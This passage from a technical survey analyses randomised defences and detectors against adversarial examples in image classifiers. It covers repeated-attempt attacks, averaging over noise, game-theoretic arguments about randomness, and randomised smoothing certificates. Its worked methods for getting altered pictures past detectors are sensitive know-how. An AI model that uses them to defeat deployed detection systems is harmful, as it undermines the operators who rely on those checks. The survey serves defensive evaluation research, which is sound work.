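where the mean and variance are taken over pictures. Suppose the average detection rate on 1,000 pictures is 50%. If P is 0.5 for every picture, going from one verdict per picture to 100 cuts the standard error from 1.6 percentage points to 0.16. If P is 0 for half the pictures and 1 for the other half, it stays at 1.6 points however many verdicts there are, and only more pictures would reduce it.

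*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) calls the usual practice of testing each finished picture on a single draw statistically invalid. That is too strong if the aim is to estimate the average success rate of one attempt, since one fresh draw per picture gives an unbiased estimate. But single-draw testing cannot distinguish 1,000 pictures that each pass half the time from 500 that always pass and 500 that never do, which matters if the attacker can try again.

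### Repeated attempts

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who submits the same input many times and needs only one success. They call the advantage of retrying the "Nag Factor". The attacker doesn't need gradients or scores, because each answer shows whether the attempt worked.

If each attempt succeeds with probability a, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

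1 − (1 − a)^N.

A 10% chance of passing per attempt becomes a 65% chance of passing at least once in 10 attempts and 88% in 20. The result is sensitive to errors in a, the chance per attempt. If a picture passes 10 times in 100 fresh verdicts, the exact 95% interval for a is 4.9% to 17.6%, so its chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts could be anywhere from 63% to 98%.

Lucas and colleagues compare a randomised classifier with a deterministic copy that picks its noise at random once and reuses it for every input. The two have the same average accuracy on a first attempt. If the randomised classifier labels a picture correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. The copy always gives the same answer for a given picture, so repeating an attempt doesn't help the attacker. The copy is safer on average over the possible choices of noise, but not for every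 picture, because if the fixed noise produces a wrong label, the attacker succeeds every time.

They tested this argument on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture, shuffled the results into groups of n, and took the vote in each group. The share of groups with a wrong majority gave each picture's error probability. As the number of attempts grew, the randomised version's accuracy fell below the deterministic version's, even with 100 copies per vote, as in the original defence. The test covered only repeated submission of unaltered pictures, so it does not show how much repetition would add to an optimised attack.

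In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts with optimised pictures. They attacked three purification defences on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and classified each picture ten times. The table gives the average accuracy on a single attempt and the share of pictures that the defence classified correctly all ten times. GDMP and LM are other defences that use diffusion models.

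| Defence | Average accuracy under attack | Correct ten times out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 42.5% | 22.7% |
| GDMP | 41.6% | 27.5% |
| LM | 16.2% | 8.0% |

Repeated attempts also produce errors without an attack. DiffPure classified clean pictures correctly 91.0% of the time, but it classified only 76.6% of them correctly on all ten attempts. If every picture had the same 9% chance of error on each attempt, the second figure would be 39%, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of pictures. An evaluator who reports an attack's success over ten attempts should therefore also report the ten-attempt error rate on clean pictures.

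One verdict per picture is not enough to estimate these figures. Wang and colleagues proved that an unbiased estimate of the chance of surviving M attempts requires at least M verdicts. For example, suppose a defence classifies a picture correctly 90% of the time. Its chance of being right ten times in a row is 35%, but an evaluator who runs it once and assumes that the answer will repeat gets an average estimate of 90%. With n verdicts, of which c are correct, the unbiased estimate is

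( c/n ) × ( (c − 1)/(n − 1) ) × … × ( (c − M + 1)/(n − M + 1) ),

which is the chance that M verdicts picked at random from the n are all correct.

Their algorithm evaluates each iteration on new draws but returns the lowest result over all iterations, which brings back the selection effect. The attack ran for up to 150 iterations with ten verdicts each. Even if the attack had no effect, a picture that the defence misclassified only once in a thousand draws would have a 78% chance of at least one error over the full 1,500 verdicts. Kassis and colleagues likewise ended an attack as soon as any of ten draws gave a wrong label. These worst-case figures probably overstate how often an attacker would succeed by submitting one finished picture ten times.

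### The case for deterministic defences

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against an optimised attack by running PGD against randomised and deterministic versions of three defences. For randomised smoothing, the two versions had about the same accuracy once each vote used at least five noisy copies. For a defence that adds noise and then refines the picture with an energy-based model, the two versions had nearly identical accuracy at all four perturbation sizes. DiffPure's accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns, and 67% with one fixed pattern. They conclude that these defences get most of their robustness from averaging or cleaning, which a deterministic system can also do.

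For DiffPure, the evidence is mixed. A drop from 88% to 67% is substantial, and the attack may have been weak, since Du and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 42% with exact gradients. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reports a larger effect for a related defence that adds noise before and during cleaning. That defence kept 47.3% accuracy against an attacker who had to average over the noise, 45.4% against one who knew the initial noise, 35.3% against one who knew the noise added during cleaning, and 16.8% against one who knew both. Lucas and colleagues fixed only DiffPure's initial noise, which they describe as its only random component. If their version still added fresh noise during cleaning, it was not fully deterministic.

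They also acknowledge that fixing the noise can invalidate the certificate that randomised smoothing normally provides. This certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size alters the majority label. It relies on fresh random samples, so it no longer holds if the attacker knows the noise in advance.

Deterministic defences are easier to test, however. Lucas and colleagues propose searching a small part of the space around a picture by brute force. They pick one to six directions, lay a grid of points over them, and run PGD in the same restricted space. If the grid finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradients are probably unreliable. On an undefended network, PGD with one start found 92% of the pictures that any of their methods showed to be vulnerable, and the grid found 98%. On the k-winners-take-all network, PGD found only 63%, and the grid found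 95%. The same search on a randomised defence would need many verdicts per grid point, because fresh noise would make each result uncertain. Lucas and colleagues recommend that designers who do use randomness also evaluate a deterministic version.

### When each failure raises an alarm

Lucas and colleagues assume that attempts take little effort and carry little risk. This assumption suits attacks on a classifier, which returns the correct label when an attempt fails. A detector flags the failed attempt, and the operator may then block the account or investigate. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker with twenty attempts would usually raise several flags before the first success, and one who could continue indefinitely would raise nine on average.

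Blocking an attacker's account limits her attempts but may not stop her. If the operator blocks an account after three flags, an attacker with a 10% chance per attempt still has a 27% chance of getting through at least once. With seven accounts, she has 21 attempts and an 89% chance. Kassis and colleagues distinguish logins, where a system might block someone after about ten tries, from spam and phishing, where the sender can keep trying because the filter does not connect one message with the next.

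Strict blocking also affects honest users. At a false positive rate of 1%, someone who submits 300 clean pictures has a 58% chance of being flagged at least three times, if the flags are independent. An operator who gets thousands of false alarms a day may not notice another nineteen. Repeated submissions of the same file would stand out, but the attacker can prepare many slightly different pictures.

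Whether another attempt is worth the risk depends on what a flag costs her. If a success is worth G to her and a flag costs C, the attempt pays on average when

a × G > (1 − a) × C.

At a = 10%, the penalty for being flagged must be at least a ninth of the prize to deter the attacker. A white-box attacker can also estimate a on her own copy of the detector, where failures alert nobody, and submit only pictures that pass often enough. The alarm is therefore a good defence when the operator can link attempts to a person, false alarms are rare enough to investigate, and the penalty is large compared with the prize. If the detector keeps the same noise draw for a whole session, repeating an identical input within that session does not help the attacker.

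### What an evaluation should report

The table lists what a reader would need to interpret an attack on a randomised detector, with made-up entries for one picture.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Steps and draws per step | k = 200 and m = 20, or 4,000 gradient computations |
| Draws per verdict | L = 30, averaged, as in the deployed detector |
| How the attack chose its final picture | Last step, without looking at any verdicts |
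| Fresh measurement | n = 300 verdicts, or 9,000 new draws |
| Flags, with a 95% interval | 3 in 300, or 0.2% to 2.9% |
| False positive rate on clean pictures, at the same L | 1% |
| Chance of passing at least once in 3 attempts | Above 99.9% |

For a whole test set, the evaluator should report the average detection rate and how it varies between pictures, and plot success against m. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* found that accuracy kept falling as m increased, but more and more slowly. Most of its tests used 20 steps of 10 draws, which left DiffPure with 56.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With 200 steps of 20 draws, accuracy fell to 48.9%. For a purification defence on ImageNet, it fell from 46.9% to 35.3%. Both k and m increased in these comparisons, so they do not show which mattered more. Plotting one curve with k fixed and another with k × m fixed would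 separate the effect of averaging from that of extra computation.

Such tests can take a lot of computation. The ImageNet test with 200 steps took about seven days on eight graphics cards for 1,024 pictures. *ADBM* (2024) reports 400,000 runs of the noise-prediction network to evaluate DiffPure on a single picture, arguing that this is justified because an unreliable test could create a false sense of security. Measuring a finished picture takes much less time than making it. For the energy-based defence, Du and colleagues needed 27 seconds per picture to recheck saved results, compared with 13 minutes to run the full evaluation again. An evaluator who saves her pictures can therefore collect one fresh verdict on each to estimate the average, and several hundred on each picture in a random subset to see how much P varies.

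## Can noise give a detector lasting protection?

Noise protects a detector from an attacker who averages over the noise draws only if no single altered picture gets past the detector on most of them. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner called randomisation the most promising direction for further work, provided someone found a way to stop adversarial examples from transferring between models. For a randomised detector, this means stopping them from transferring between draws.

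Suppose a detector's noise has 100 equally likely draws, and any altered picture within the budget can both fool the classifier and pass the detector on at most 5 of them. The attacker then succeeds at most 5% of the time, however many draws she averages over. Having many possible draws does not guarantee such a limit. Dropout has an enormous number of masks, yet Carlini and Wagner's altered pictures passed the detector under nearly all of them.

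Designers usually test for transfer by optimising a picture against one draw and trying it on the others, but this test is too weak. The detector with two settings and a threshold of 2 passes it, although x = 0 gets past both settings. The filters in *DRIFT* also pass, although averaging over them cut accuracy to 38.6%. If the first detector's threshold is lowered to 0.9, no x gets past both settings, which is the property a designer needs.

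A detector must also pass clean pictures on nearly every draw of its noise. If the attacker can give an altered picture of a ship the same internal features as a clean picture of a frog, the altered picture will pass on nearly every draw as well. Logit matching beat the log-odds detector this way. Preventing transfer between draws therefore probably requires a classifier whose features are hard to imitate, and such a classifier would already be fairly robust without noise.

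### Robustness from unstable answers

Gao and colleagues argue in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that noise makes a classifier robust only to the extent that it makes the answers unstable. Their example replaces the picture with a single number x, drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and mean +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best classifier without noise returns the sign of x. The attacker can move x by up to 1. The defence adds Gaussian noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 to x before taking the sign.

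They define robust accuracy as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. Without noise, the classifier gets Φ(1) = 84.1% of all inputs right before the attack and Φ(0) = 50% right under attack, so robust accuracy is 0.5/0.841 = 59.4%. The last column of the table is the product of accuracy before the attack and robust accuracy.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Right before and after the attack |
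|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise, original boundary | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise, boundary retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Noise, boundary retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

(The paper's appendix once gives 67.7% instead of 70.4%, but its own formula gives 70.4%.)

Adding noise raises robust accuracy by 11 percentage points and lowers clean accuracy by 13. Retraining corrects for the noise's mean by moving the boundary from 0 to 1, which recovers some clean accuracy but reduces robustness. A majority vote over many draws then cancels the remaining noise and restores the original classifier. Gao and colleagues prove that in this setting robust accuracy falls steadily as the defended classifier agrees more often with the undefended one. When they retrained real networks on randomly processed photographs, the same attack became more effective.

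The results look even less favourable in the last column, where the share of all inputs that survive the attack never changes. Robust accuracy therefore rises only because the noise has already spoiled some of the inputs that would otherwise be included in the calculation. Whether this share stays constant depends on the attacker's budget. With a budget of 0.5, retrained noise lowers it from 69.1% to 63.8%, and with a budget of 2, retrained noise raises it from 15.9% to 24.0%.

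The example leaves out one possible benefit of noise. When the input is a single number, the attacker's best move is always towards the other class, whatever noise the detector draws. With a picture, the best change may differ from draw to draw, and not knowing the draw could then make her attack less effective.

The trade-off carries over only partly to detectors. A detector whose decision on clean pictures varies from draw to draw raises false alarms, and averaging over draws removes the variation but leaves a fixed target. Averaging does not turn a detector like the log-odds test back into an undefended classifier, because the shift in the logits that the test measures remains however many draws are averaged. Any protection that remains comes from what the detector measures, not from its unpredictability.

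Measurements of ROSS, the 2026 detector that scores 25 noisy copies of each picture to spot unfamiliar ones, show both effects. Stoica and colleagues varied the noise strength on CIFAR-10 and measured the AUC with and without an 8/255-budget attack that makes unfamiliar pictures look familiar.

| Noise strength | AUC without attack | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 43.9% |
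| 0.1 | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% |

Adding noise raises the AUC under attack up to a point, but even the best value is close to the 50% of random guessing, and detection on ordinary inputs steadily worsens. Increasing the number of copies from 5 to 100 left the AUC under attack at 54.8%, so the gain seems to come from smoothing the score. The attack did not account for the noise, and one that did might lower these figures further.

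### Can a random defence beat every fixed one?

In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose fixed choice is known always loses, while one who chooses at random does not. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, found something similar for classifiers with two classes. Their white-box attacker makes one fixed change to each input, and pays a penalty λ for every input she changes. (In another version, the penalty depends on the size of the change.)

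With this penalty, no pair of fixed strategies is stable. Once the defender adapts to an attack, a different attack becomes better, and the defender has to adapt again. Pinot and colleagues prove that for any fixed classifier, some mixture does better. To build it, the defender adds a second classifier that is the best response to the optimal attack on the first, and picks the first with a probability above both λ and 1 − λ. In their illustration, the attacker succeeds on 8 points against the original classifier, on 7 after adversarial training, and on an average of 6.5 against a mixture.

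Their mixture of real networks seemed to raise CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 42% to 55%, but the ARC attack later reversed results of this kind. The theorem still holds, because it assumes exact best responses, which trained networks only approximate. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) have since derived necessary and sufficient conditions for such ensembles to be useful, in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*.

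*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict this. It shows that for any random classifier with two classes, some fixed classifier is at least as robust, and it describes where to find that fixed classifier for randomised ensembles and for noise added to inputs or weights.

Because detectors have only two verdicts, a short argument shows that for any noisy detector, some fixed detector does at least as well. Let P(x) be the probability that the noisy detector flags picture x, and let each fixed detector flag x whenever P(x) is above a cutoff α. If P(x) = 0.3, then 30% of the cutoffs between 0 and 1 flag x. Averaged over all cutoffs, the false positive rate therefore equals the noisy detector's. At every cutoff, the attacker's best picture is the one with the lowest P, so the average detection rate under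 the best attack is also the same. At least one cutoff must do as well as the average, however the operator weighs false alarms against missed attacks.

Suppose a noisy detector flags every clean picture 5% of the time. The best attack lowers P to 20% for half the pictures and to 90% for the rest, so the detector catches 55% of attacks. A fixed detector that flags a picture whenever P is above 10% would catch every attack and never flag a clean picture. It would need many draws to estimate P accurately, but it would gain nothing from the draws being unpredictable. The argument assumes that the attacker finds the best picture. In practice, she may find one detector harder to optimise against than the other.

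The penalty can explain why the two results differ. Suppose the penalty for changing an input is 0.3 and a success is worth 1. The attacker's expected net gain is then 0.7 if she is certain to succeed and 0.2 if she has an even chance. A mixture that halves her chance of success therefore reduces her net gain by more than half, an effect that the argument about cutoffs leaves out.

Randomness can also help if some adversarial pictures are worth more to the attacker than others. Suppose a mild alteration is worth 1 and a strong one 2, and the detector never flags the mild one. If it flags the strong one half the time, the attacker's expected gain is 1 with either alteration. A fixed detector that always flags the strong alteration also limits her to 1, but it raises twice as many false alarms on clean pictures that resemble strongly altered ones. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial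 Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) also treats classification as a game, and its optimal defence amounts to choosing at random among classifiers with fixed thresholds.

A third exception needs at least three classes. Suppose an attacker can change a ship and a frog into the same picture, a frog and a truck into another, and a truck and a ship into a third. A fixed classifier can protect only one of the three originals, because protecting the ship means labelling both of the pictures it can become as "ship". A classifier that picks between the two possible labels at random gives each original a 50% chance, which beats the fixed classifier's average of 33%. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study such cases and conclude that randomness can matter a great deal. Randomness helps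 the classifier here, but a detector attached to a fixed classifier still has only two verdicts.

These exceptions all hold even if the attacker knows the noise distribution. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* proves that when both sides may randomise, the lowest error rate the defender can guarantee equals the highest error rate an attacker can force without seeing the classifier. Knowing the design of an optimal random defence therefore gives the attacker no further advantage against it.

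A designer who wants a fixed defence can also draw the noise once, in advance. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that if a classifier is built from enough pre-drawn noise settings, its error under attack is, with high probability, close to that of the randomised original. The number of settings needed grows with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has. In the paper's experiments, training the classifier on the noise it would later use improved accuracy.

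### A secret choice of features

When a secret key fixes the detector's random choice, the attacker cannot sample that choice, but she can sample other possible ones. Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, tested both points on detectors of photo editing. One detected contrast adjustment and another detected median filtering, which smooths a picture by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. The full detectors used 686 statistics of neighbouring pixels, and the secured ones used a random subset of k of them.

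An attack on the full detectors always succeeded. When Chen and colleagues tried the same altered pictures on detectors with 20 secret features, 36% to 55% got past the contrast detector and 29% to 59% got past the filtering detector, depending on how far the attack had pushed them over the boundary. Without an attack, the contrast detector missed 1.3% of edited pictures and the filtering detector missed 0%.

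Their theory gives two reasons for the improvement. The attack may move the selected features too little, or it may move them in the wrong direction, since the best direction for 686 features may be nearly useless for a particular 20. If the direction is wrong, a stronger attack doesn't help much. Rescaling all the features to the same spread increased this second effect and made the detectors considerably more secure.

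They then tried an attacker who knows k but not the subset. She trains 50 or 100 detectors on her own random subsets and attacks their average output, much as EOT does. The attack worked better with 100 detectors than with 50. Overall, though, it was only about as effective as the attack on the full detector, and for median filtering it was always less effective. They took this as confirmation that choosing the subset secretly improves security.

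This is better evidence than Barni and colleagues' later test, whose attacker didn't know about the selection, but it doesn't show what a stronger attack could do. There are about 10³⁸ ways to choose 20 features from 686, and the attack's success rate was still rising at 100 detectors. The test also used features without rescaling, so it doesn't show how well the more secure version would resist attack. The attacker couldn't query the real detector either, which might have shown her which changes work.

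Noise without a key gives much less protection once the attacker knows about it. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) compared three randomised defences, including their own, which adds a random amount to each pixel and then reduces the number of colour levels. Their defence resisted attackers with partial knowledge better than the same defence without noise. White-box attacks with BPDA and EOT defeated all three, although these attacks needed more steps or larger changes when there was more randomness. The researchers suggest that randomness may be enough where an attacker has to work in real time or can make only small changes.

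### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a good detector would also provide a good classifier. Take a classifier and detector that together are robust up to a distance ε. This means that they accept a clean ship and label it correctly, and that they either flag or correctly label every altered version within ε. Tramèr turns them into a classifier with no option to flag, which is robust up to ε/2:

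1. If the detector accepts the picture, return its label.
2. If the detector flags it, search for an accepted picture within ε/2 and return that picture's label.

Suppose the attacker has changed the ship picture by at most ε/2. The search can always succeed, because the clean picture is within ε/2 of the attacked one. Any accepted picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean picture, so its label must be right. By the same reasoning, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

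The search is far too slow to use on a neural network, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computation does, so a detector whose results imply a record-breaking classifier deserves the same suspicion as a paper that claims one outright. For example, suppose a detector misses 5% of attacks at 8/255 and flags 5% of clean pictures, and its classifier has a 5% error rate. These figures imply a classifier with at least 85% accuracy at 4/255, while the best Tramèr could find had 79%.

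He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers better than any known. For example, Feinman and colleagues' results implied a classifier with at least 43% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the best known classifier had 36%. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Roth and colleagues' log-odds detector was one of the two that passed, because its results implied only 66% accuracy and classifiers had already reached 79%. Logit matching with EOT still reduced its detection rate to 0%, so a detector's claimed results can pass this check and be false.

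Tramèr says his results extend easily to random detectors, but he leaves open whether a similar proof could show that randomness adds little robustness. The argument about cutoffs partly answers this question for detectors, since it turns any noisy detector into a fixed one that is at least as good against an attacker who only wants to pass.

### Guarantees from Gaussian noise

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies, offers protection that an attacker cannot average away. If the classifier returns "ship" with probability p on a copy with Gaussian noise of strength σ, then after any change of ℓ2 length d the probability is still at least

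Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The worst case is a classifier with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the change. "Ship" keeps its majority while this bound is above one half, so no change shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The bound covers every picture within that distance, so it doesn't matter how many draws the attacker takes or how good her optimiser is.

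The defender's draws do matter, because she has to estimate p. If all n noisy copies return "ship", she can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). The certified distance R is then as follows.

| Draws, all returning "ship" | Certified distance |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

Tramèr's proof also works in reverse, which turns this certificate into a certified detector. The detector flags every picture whose label it cannot certify up to ε/2. If it can certify a clean ship this far, and an attacker moves the ship by at most ε, it cannot also certify the altered picture as a frog, because the point halfway between the two would have to be both a ship and a frog. So it has to flag an altered picture labelled a frog, unless the estimate of p is wrong. At 99.9% confidence, the estimate is wrong in at most one check in a thousand,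 but an attacker with 1,000 attempts could have up to a 63% chance of getting through. Reducing the error rate to one in a million takes twice as many draws for the same certified distance.

The guarantee covers only small changes. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of 1.74, so the detector must certify a distance of 0.87. With σ = 0.5, this requires 95.9% of noisy copies to agree. On a photograph 224 pixels square, the same budget allows an ℓ2 change of 12.2, and certifying half of that at σ = 0.5 would take about 10³⁴ draws. Stronger noise increases the distance that can be certified but makes the classifier less accurate. The ImageNet networks that Gao and colleagues used were 76% accurate without noise, 67% when trained and tested with σ = 0.25, and 57% with σ = 0.5. A certified detector would also flag every clean picture that it could not certify.

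The same inequality limits how often a detector that uses only noisy copies of a picture can flag an altered one. If it uses one copy, with σ = 0.25, and flags a clean picture 1% of the time, it can flag a version altered by an ℓ2 distance of 0.25 at most 9.2% of the time. The limit rises to 37% with four copies and 99.6% with 25, so it restricts only detectors that use few copies.

Certified detectors do not have to use noise. Tramèr cites a deterministic method that guarantees 37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when it is allowed to flag images. The best certified classifier he lists guarantees 39% at 4/255, almost exactly the result expected from his proof. The corresponding figures are 32% for the detector at 16/255 and 33% for the classifier at 8/255.

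Median smoothing, which ROSS uses, can provide a guarantee too. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a change of ℓ2 length σ can raise the median score no higher than the 84th percentile of the scores on noisy copies of the original picture. Stoica and colleagues report no such guarantee, and one would not cover the budgets they tested. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 change of 0.87, which is 8.7 times their σ if both use a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A defender would need about 10¹⁸ noisy copies to estimate the percentile that bounds the median after a change that large, and ROSS uses 25.
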